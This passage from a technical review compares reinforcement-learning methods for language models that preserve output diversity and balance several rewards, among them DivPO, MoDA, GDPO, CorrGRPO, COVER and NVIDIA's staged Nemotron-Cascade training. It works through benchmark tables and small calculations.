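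Both papers also tested their methods on generating drug-like molecules, where the goal is to find many different candidates. On one of the two tasks, GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,433 high-scoring molecules for the baseline method, REINVENT, and 5,635 for MARA. On the same task, Sinha and colleagues report 1 molecule for REINVENT and 1,478 for their method. The baseline results are so different that the setups must differ in some important way, so the two papers' results aren't comparable.

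### Choosing rare examples and replaying them

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO loss but change which pairs of responses the model trains on. DPO usually trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, uses the rarest of the high-scoring responses as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring responses as the rejected one. They argue that raising β, which keeps the model closer to the original, is no substitute because the original matches human preferences less well.

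When asked to invent a random person with a name, birthplace and job, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Training with Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) produced up to 30% more variety than the original model and up to 46% more than DPO, without a loss of quality. It also increased variety in a story-writing task by 75%, with similar quality ratings.

*Mode replay*, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, protects correct solutions that the model has already found. The first time a rollout reaches a new solution mode, the method stores that solution. Training then alternates ordinary RL with imitation of the stored solutions, giving each mode equal weight however often the model produces it. For a problem with a set B of stored solutions, the added loss is

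−(1/|B|) · Σ ln π(e|x) / |e|

where e is a stored solution and |e| its length in tokens. RL can't reinforce a solution that the policy has stopped sampling, but imitation can. Mode replay raised both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions for models of three sizes, and did better on both than eight other RL methods on average across five kinds of problem. It can't help with a solution that the model never finds, and it needs a program that can tell solution modes apart.

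### Variety only when the user wants it

More variety isn't always better. If factoring succeeds 95% of the time and the quadratic formula 90%, a model that splits evenly between them is right 92.5% of the time, so it would do better by always factoring. Some questions, such as Einstein's date of birth, have only one right answer.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) deals with this by making variety depend on the prompt. Its training method, MoDA, gives the model the same question six times, with system prompts from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each response earns a reward for quality. If its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's responses, it also earns a reward for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. Without the threshold, the model could earn rewards for strange or irrelevant text. After training, a user who wants one good answer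 can leave out the role.

When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 after. On a set of open-ended prompts, a measure of variety in meaning rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. The numbered roles had much less effect without the training.

The gains were uneven. Variety hardly changed when the model proposed titles and abstracts for scientific papers. With reasoning switched on, variety tripled on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended requests, but quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4. In one example, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six when asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. After training, the model named a different book in each of the six roles, but one was *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel that fits the request less well.

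### Do instructions still work?

Jin and colleagues tested several entropy-control methods on tasks outside their maths training. The table shows results on IF-Eval and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IF-Eval, average success | IF-Eval, at least one success in 64 | LiveCodeBench, average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.7% | 80.5% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | 29.8% | 70.4% | 12.4% |
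| Adaptive entropy bonus | 29.7% | 69.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-higher | 31.4% | 66.2% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 31.1% | 69.1% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 30.8% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | 31.9% | 66.1% | 6.9% |

All five methods kept entropy at least ten times as high as GRPO did, but none preserved the range of instructions the model could follow. They raised average success by two points at most, while the share of prompts with at least one success fell further than under GRPO. They also lost much of GRPO's improvement in coding. Small differences may be noise, but the results don't support the idea that higher entropy in maths training keeps a model more responsive to other requests.

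Training methods that reward variety can greatly reduce instruction following, though some reduce it only slightly. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off scored 78.4% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval before training, 77.3% after DivPO and 76.9% after MoDA. After DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a variety score, it scored 53.0% when trained on the same data as MoDA and 73.0% when trained on DARLING's own recommended data.

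Neither these methods nor Dierking and colleagues' stance-distribution matching comes with a test of whether the model can adopt a stated viewpoint. MoDA's roles come closest, but a user can't know in advance which answer role 4 will give.

None of the papers train the finished model on a new reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues come closest, finding that with mode replay, more groups of rollouts contained both right and wrong answers and so provided a training signal, but for the original reward. A method that keeps more behaviours common enough to appear in rollouts should also make later training easier, but only if the new reward favours one of those behaviours. For example, if a model can solve an equation in three ways but takes 2,000 words for each, a brevity reward has no short answers to reinforce.

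## Does training on several rewards solve the problem?

Developers who know in advance what they will want from a model can reward it from the start. DeepSeek did this with its reward for sticking to one language, and Shi and colleagues did it by mixing unanswerable problems into maths training. The usual way to combine rewards is *scalarization*, which turns them into one number, normally a weighted sum:

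s = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + … + w_n · r_n

The training algorithm treats s like any other reward, so a small β still concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest total. Adding a second reward changes which responses have the highest total, but it doesn't by itself make the policy more varied.

### What GRPO loses when it adds rewards up

Suppose a model writes two responses to each question, and each response can earn one point for being correct and one for staying within a length limit. On one question the responses total 0 and 1, and on another they total 0 and 2. As Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out, GRPO gives the same advantages on both questions:

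| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Each reward normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

(They divide by G − 1 instead of G when they calculate the standard deviation. The other convention gives advantages of ±1, and the tie remains.)

Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, as in the last column. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

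The tie is between two questions, but within one question, GRPO gives a response more credit for meeting both aims than for meeting only one. If four responses to a question earn total rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, their advantages are −0.78, −0.78, +0.26 and +1.31. So GRPO gives questions the wrong relative weight, which is less serious than ignoring the second aim.

With equal weights, GDPO doesn't help when three responses total 1 each, two because they are correct and the third because it is short, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. The two rewards are exact opposites in that group, so their normalized values cancel and every advantage is still zero.

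A simpler repair is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does. The advantages in the example are then ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, with one reward for the right calls and another for the required output format. The results are averages over five runs:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.9% | 4.7% |
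| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale. Its advantage over GRPO was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

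### The easier reward comes first

Liu and colleagues also trained three reasoning models on maths, with one point for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. The length point is much easier to earn. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

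On AIME 2024, all three models were less accurate after training than before, regardless of the training method. Lowering the weight on length helped little. For the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

A small calculation shows why the weight has to fall so far. Suppose that on a hard problem long answers are right 20% of the time and short ones 5%. The average rewards are:

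| Reward | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate points, weight 1 on length | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Separate points, weight 0.25 on length | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Length point only for correct answers | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With separate points, the short answer scores higher unless the weight is below 0.15. In the last row, an answer earns the length point only if it is correct, and the long answer scores higher on this problem. On an easy problem, where long answers are right 95% of the time and short ones 90%, the short answer still scores higher, by 1.80 to 0.95. A conditional reward therefore favors short answers mainly where they reduce accuracy only slightly.

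Liu and colleagues found that it worked better in practice too:

| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate points | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate points | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length point | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length point | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The model in the last row improves on the starting model in both columns. Its accuracy gain amounts to less than one AIME problem, but the drop in overlong responses is large. Changing the weight of the length point also had a steadier effect once the point was conditional.

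Adding rewards can create new trade-offs. On coding problems, Liu and colleagues added a third reward for programs that run without errors. With GDPO, the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5% while the pass rate barely changed. On Taco, another coding benchmark, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

### Rewards that overlap

Some rewards partly measure the same thing. A program can't pass all its tests without running, so a reward for running and a reward for passing overlap. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that GRPO already discounts such overlap, because the variance of a sum includes the covariance:

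Var(r₁ + r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2 · Cov(r₁, r₂)

If two right-or-wrong rewards each have a 50% success rate, a response that earns both scores 1 point above the average total. Its advantage is 1.41 if the rewards are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

The discount fails when one reward has a much larger scale than the others. In an example by Hu and colleagues, two small rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but a third accounts for 91% of the total variance, so the overlap between the first two barely affects the result. Their method replaces the covariances with correlations ρ, which have no scale:

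A_i = (total reward of response i − average total) / √(sum of all ρ between pairs of rewards, including each with itself)

In the earlier two-response example, this gives ±0.5 on both questions, which brings back the tie that GDPO removes. The methods differ on how much a second reward should count. Discounting makes sense for running and passing tests, because code that passes its tests must also run. It makes less sense for correctness and brevity, which are separate achievements even though they may happen to agree in a small group of responses.

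Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with seven rewards for code. The model solved 14.9% of 228 test problems before training, 15.8% after GRPO, 16.2% after GDPO and 24.1% after CorrGRPO. But CorrGRPO made no progress on one of the seven aims, writing programs that run without errors. The share that did so was 80.7% both before and after CorrGRPO, while GRPO raised it to 85.5%.

For a given group of responses, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number, so it can't change which responses the update favours, only how much each question counts. The size of the gain is therefore surprising. In a further test, adding the correlation step to GDPO lowered its average over four coding benchmarks from 48.9% to 48.2%.

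### When one aim improves and another falls

Better normalization doesn't guarantee that every aim improves. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study training runs in which some aims improve while another declines from its peak, which they call *cross-objective interference*. Their main test rewards accuracy, conciseness and clarity on MATH-500. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone and on all three with equal weights:

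| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% |
| Clarity only | 13.4% |
| Conciseness only | 0% |
| All three | 35.9% |

The second and third rows show that training on a single reward can badly damage the objectives it leaves out. Training on all three rewards prevented the worst of this damage, but accuracy was 18 points lower than with training on accuracy alone. During the three-reward training, accuracy rose to about 50% and then fell while the other two objectives improved.

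The same thing happened on a coding benchmark, where programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the article, since a four-token summary can contain few errors, but their coverage of it fell from 24.1% to 5.4%.

Interference depends heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang tried ten ways of combining the rewards on each of three small models. They found interference in 18 of the 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5 models, but in only one of the ten on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the run that used a plain weighted sum. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from its peak on every model they tested except Qwen3-8B-Base.

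### The covariance account

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a formula much like the one Cho and colleagues derived for safety. After a small idealized training step of size η, the average of reward r_m changes by

Δr_m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s)

where s is the weighted total, and the covariance runs over the current policy's responses to a prompt and is then averaged over prompts. An aim improves if the responses that score well on it also tend to have a high total.

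Suppose 30% of responses are correct and long, 10% correct and short, 20% wrong and long, and 40% wrong and short. The variance of correctness is 0.24, and its covariance with shortness is −0.10. With equal weights of 0.5, the covariance of correctness with the total is

0.5 · 0.24 − 0.5 · 0.10 = 0.07

so accuracy rises. With weights of 0.25 on correctness and 0.75 on shortness it is −0.015, and accuracy falls. The figures also change as the policy changes, so the same weights can help an aim early in training and harm it later.

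On IFEval prompts, the formula correctly identified helpfulness as the objective that would decline. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total reward on 42% of training prompts, a far larger share than any other objective. It fell by 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, while constraint following rose by 0.19.

On MATH-500, however, accuracy fell 14 points from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts. On XSum, coverage collapsed with a negative covariance on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the formula describing only a single step. That can't fully explain them, because steps that each raised accuracy would raise it overall. The formula also leaves out the effects of larger steps and of weights that all prompts share, and it describes the training problems, whereas the scores come from other problems. The model trained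 on only 300 problems, 60% of MATH-500, and even when it trained on accuracy alone, accuracy ended 6 points below its peak.

To explain why models differ, they prove a second result. If certain conditions hold, the gradient can be small only when the total reward is close to its maximum:

½ · ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

V is the average total, V* is its maximum, and μ is a number that depends on the model. One part of μ is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the best response. This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 1%. If μ isn't positive, there is no guarantee, and training can stall at a policy that satisfies only the easy aims. A model that already gives good all-round answers fairly often therefore has a better chance of avoiding this. The result applies only to the total, which can rise even if one of its parts falls.

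### Raising the weight of a struggling aim

Lu and Jiang's remedy is COVER, which an earlier version of the paper called CTWA. It tracks the covariance between each reward and the actual training updates, smoothed over recent steps. Whenever this value c falls below a target c*, the method raises the aim's weight:

ln w ← ln w + η_w · (c* − c)

It never lowers a weight. If c stays at 0.1, the target is 0.4 and η_w is 0.05, the logarithm of the weight rises by 0.015 per step, and after 100 steps the weight is 4.5 times its original size. If three objectives start with equal weights and the other two stay fixed, this objective's share of the total weight grows from 33% to 69%.

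The target for accuracy made a large difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base:

| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain weighted sum) | 35.8% | 14.9 points |
| 0.15 | 35.1% | 16.5 points |
| 0.20 | 38.9% | 12.8 points |
| 0.30 | 38.3% | 11.7 points |
| 0.40 | 43.5% | 10.1 points |

With a covariance target of 0.15, the setting in the earlier version, the method did no better than a plain weighted sum. With targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. In the run with a target of 0.40, it ended at 74% of the total. This is close to a fixed schedule that steadily raises the weight on accuracy, so comparing the two would show whether measuring the covariance adds anything. The score for conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86, and accuracy was still 10 points below what training on accuracy alone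 achieved.

COVER also reduced the drop on the coding benchmark from 14.1 to 9.0 points, but it didn't prevent the collapse on XSum. Lu and Jiang say it works best when performance on an objective declines gradually, because a sudden collapse leaves too little time for the weights to adjust.

### Other ways to set the weights

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, let the weights follow the gradients instead. If g_i is the gradient for aim i, its weight is multiplied at each step by

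exp(τ · g_i · (g₁ + … + g_n))

where the dots between gradients are dot products and τ sets the speed, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. An aim gains weight if it still has a large gradient of its own or if improving it also helps the others. In their runs, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy.

With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, dynamic weighting kept accuracy at 83.6%, about the same as with fixed weights, while the average response was 650 tokens long instead of 831 to 861. These figures are averages over the best checkpoints from each run, so they may not show a later decline. When Lu and Jiang tried dynamic weighting on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, accuracy reached 67% and then fell to 51%.

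A second method from the 2025 paper multiplies all rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, using a larger factor after the model reaches a new best combination of scores. This should have no effect under standard GRPO, because the normalization cancels any factor that a whole group shares. Yet in one of the three GRPO settings, the method appeared to raise accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shorten responses by 82 tokens. Differences of that size may therefore be due to chance.

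Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason not to fix the weights. A policy is on the *Pareto front* if no available policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on accuracy and brevity. All three are on the front. With weights that sum to 1, the balanced policy always totals 0.4, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects the balanced policy.

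A language model can also choose at random between the first two, which averages 0.5 on each aim and beats the balanced policy on both. Average scores can therefore look good even though every response completely fails one aim. A conditional reward, or a bonus only for responses that meet both aims, addresses this more directly than changing the weights.

Constrained training starts from a minimum for each secondary aim instead of a weight. The developer picks a main reward and a floor f for another reward r, and the weight λ on that reward follows

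λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ · (f − average r))

If clarity averages 0.4, the floor is 0.9 and η_λ is 0.01, then λ grows by 0.005 per step. When clarity rises above the floor, λ shrinks again, so the model isn't pushed to be ever clearer at the cost of accuracy. (Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses this approach to maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.)

Lu and Jiang included this method in their comparison, with accuracy as the main reward and floors for conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it reached 44% accuracy, slightly above COVER's 42%, but its responses were three to four times as long. A floor protects an aim only up to the level the developer sets, and because λ starts at zero and grows slowly, the aim can be below its floor for much of training. Shen's fixed penalty for breaking a limit applies from the first step, but the developer has to know how large to make it.

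### One domain after another

Instead of adding rewards together, developers can use them one at a time. NVIDIA did this for *Nemotron-Cascade*: after SFT, the models went through RLHF, then RL on instruction following, maths, competitive programming and software engineering. The 8-billion-parameter model, which can answer with or without long reasoning, scored as follows. ArenaHard uses an AI judge to rate answers to open-ended requests:

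| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| RL on instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| RL on maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Both coding stages | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

From the third stage on, no score fell by more than about two points, although each stage trained on a single kind of task. RLHF was the exception, lowering the IFEval score by 21 points. NVIDIA says this happened because the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval and the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that can conflict with strict instructions.

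The next stage, about 3,000 steps of RL on instructions, reversed the loss. It raised IFEval from 50.1 to 90.4, well above the score before RLHF. So a model can still learn from a very different reward right after hundreds of steps of RL on another. The table doesn't show whether this model learned as fast as one without RLHF would have.

A strict program that checks instructions has its own blind spot. If a prompt asks for a summary of at most 300 words, a terrible summary of 250 words earns full marks. NVIDIA dealt with this in two ways. For the model that always reasons at length, it used a conditional reward:

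r = 1 + sigmoid(q) if the response obeys the instruction, otherwise 0

where q is the reward model's score, normalized within the group. An obedient response of average quality earns 1.5, one that is a standard deviation better earns 1.73, and a brilliant response that breaks the instruction earns nothing. ArenaHard still fell from 89.9 to 86.3, while IFEval rose from 45.5 to 83.3. For the model in the table, NVIDIA ran this stage only with long reasoning switched off, and ArenaHard fell by 2.1 points.

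### Why there was so little forgetting

NVIDIA's main argument is that a model keeps producing old behaviour during RL if that behaviour still earns reward. This holds only for the prompts in the current stage. During the maths stage, the model gets no requests for a 300-word summary, so something else has to preserve its ability to follow them.

The other reasons NVIDIA gives seem more relevant here. Many of the rewards encourage the same behavior, such as less rambling, which helps in every domain. NVIDIA also kept the overlap between the stages' prompts as small as possible. In an early experiment, leaving maths questions in the RLHF stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, apparently because the reward model scores maths less reliably than a checker does. Finally, NVIDIA ordered the stages from general to specialized so that broad training wouldn't overwrite narrow skills.

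The training settings may also have mattered. Each batch of rollouts was used for only one update, which slowed the loss of entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. RL on instructions lowered entropy, but NVIDIA reports that maths and coding RL at a higher sampling temperature returned it to a normal level. Entropy collapse in one stage is therefore not necessarily permanent.

The order of the training stages mattered a great deal. NVIDIA first tried maths and code before RLHF, then found that starting with RLHF gave the maths stage a stronger model to build on and made that stage shorter. Similarly, Cai and colleagues lost much more performance when maths came before chat than when chat came first. Both results suggest that open-ended training should come before training with a strict checker.

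But this rule doesn't always hold. Training on instruction following before RLHF gave much worse results in this project, yet the same order worked well for Nemotron-Cascade 2. The right order probably depends on the reward model and the data, so developers have to test it.

### Training on everything at once

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mixed prompts from different reasoning domains in joint RL, according to *Nemotron-Cascade*. Mixing has an advantage for responsiveness because every objective keeps producing updates and none goes through a long stage without training. NVIDIA's objections to mixing are largely practical. A program can check a maths answer almost instantly, but running code takes far longer, so a mixed batch has to wait for its slowest part. Separate stages also let developers choose the response length and other settings for each domain.

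The stage-by-stage scores show that sequential training can work, but not that it works better than mixed training. Testing that would require two runs that start from the same model and use the same data and amount of compute, one in stages and one mixed. Entropy would also be worth measuring, because Omni-Thinker's results suggest that mixing creative writing with maths and code could keep it steadier than a long stage of maths or code alone.

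Some developers have avoided the problem by keeping separate models. Alibaba first released Qwen3 as models that could answer either instantly or after long reasoning. It later went back to separate versions, and the dedicated reasoning models did significantly better at reasoning than the combined ones. GPT-5 originally sent each request to either a quick-answer model or a reasoning model.

*Nemotron-Cascade* suggests that this split can be avoided. After the maths stage, its combined 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.9 on AIME 2025 and 67.4 on LiveCodeBench v6, while the version that only reasons at length scored 80.2 and 68.1. NVIDIA credits SFT data that included answers in both styles to the same general prompts, and RLHF batches split equally between the two styles. The model therefore practised switching between the styles as well as using each one.

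### Aims that training never included

All these methods require someone to list the aims in advance. There is less evidence on whether the trained model also responds to aims that nobody listed.

RL on a wide range of instructions improves performance on less familiar ones to some extent. In the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model, this stage of training raised the score on IFEval, whose types of constraint appeared in the training data, by 40 points. It raised the score on IFBench, which tests less familiar constraints, by 16 points, to 40.5. So the model became better at following instructions in general, but by much less than the IFEval gain suggests.

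A model may do worse in a new setting even on the aims it was rewarded for. Hu and colleagues trained agents with one point for finishing a user's task and one for ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. In the training environment, GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both aims and raised its success on tasks without an attack from 38% to 90%. On a different benchmark, its success on such tasks fell from 65% to 30%, a loss that testing only in the training environment would have missed. With CorrGRPO, it fell only to 60%, and the other two models did as well as before or better on that benchmark.

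Another approach is to let the user set the weights. In a *reward-conditioned* model, the prompt states how much each aim matters, and training scores the response with the same weights. Suppose a thorough answer scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity, a short one scores 0.7 and 1, and the reference model finds them equally likely. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is:

| Weights in the prompt | Total, thorough answer | Total, short answer | Optimal policy |
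|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | Thorough answer 2.7 times as likely |
| Accuracy 0.5, brevity 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Short answer 20 times as likely |

With fixed weights, heavy optimization would push the model toward the same kind of answer for every user. When the user's request states the weights, heavy optimization makes the model more responsive to that request, because ignoring the weights lowers the reward. L1 applies the same idea to a single aim, since it was rewarded for matching a requested length.

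A related method trains one policy for each aim and mixes the finished policies in proportions the user chooses. Lu and colleagues note that both approaches normally use fixed-weight sums or mixtures, so they can miss the same balanced policies on the Pareto front. They also need either training examples across the range of weights or separate policies to mix.

Neither approach gives the user a control for an aim that has no reward. For example, a user can't request a second method of proof through controls for accuracy and brevity. The user has to rely on ordinary instruction following for that, and the developer can protect it by including varied requests in training and rewarding the model only when it meets them.
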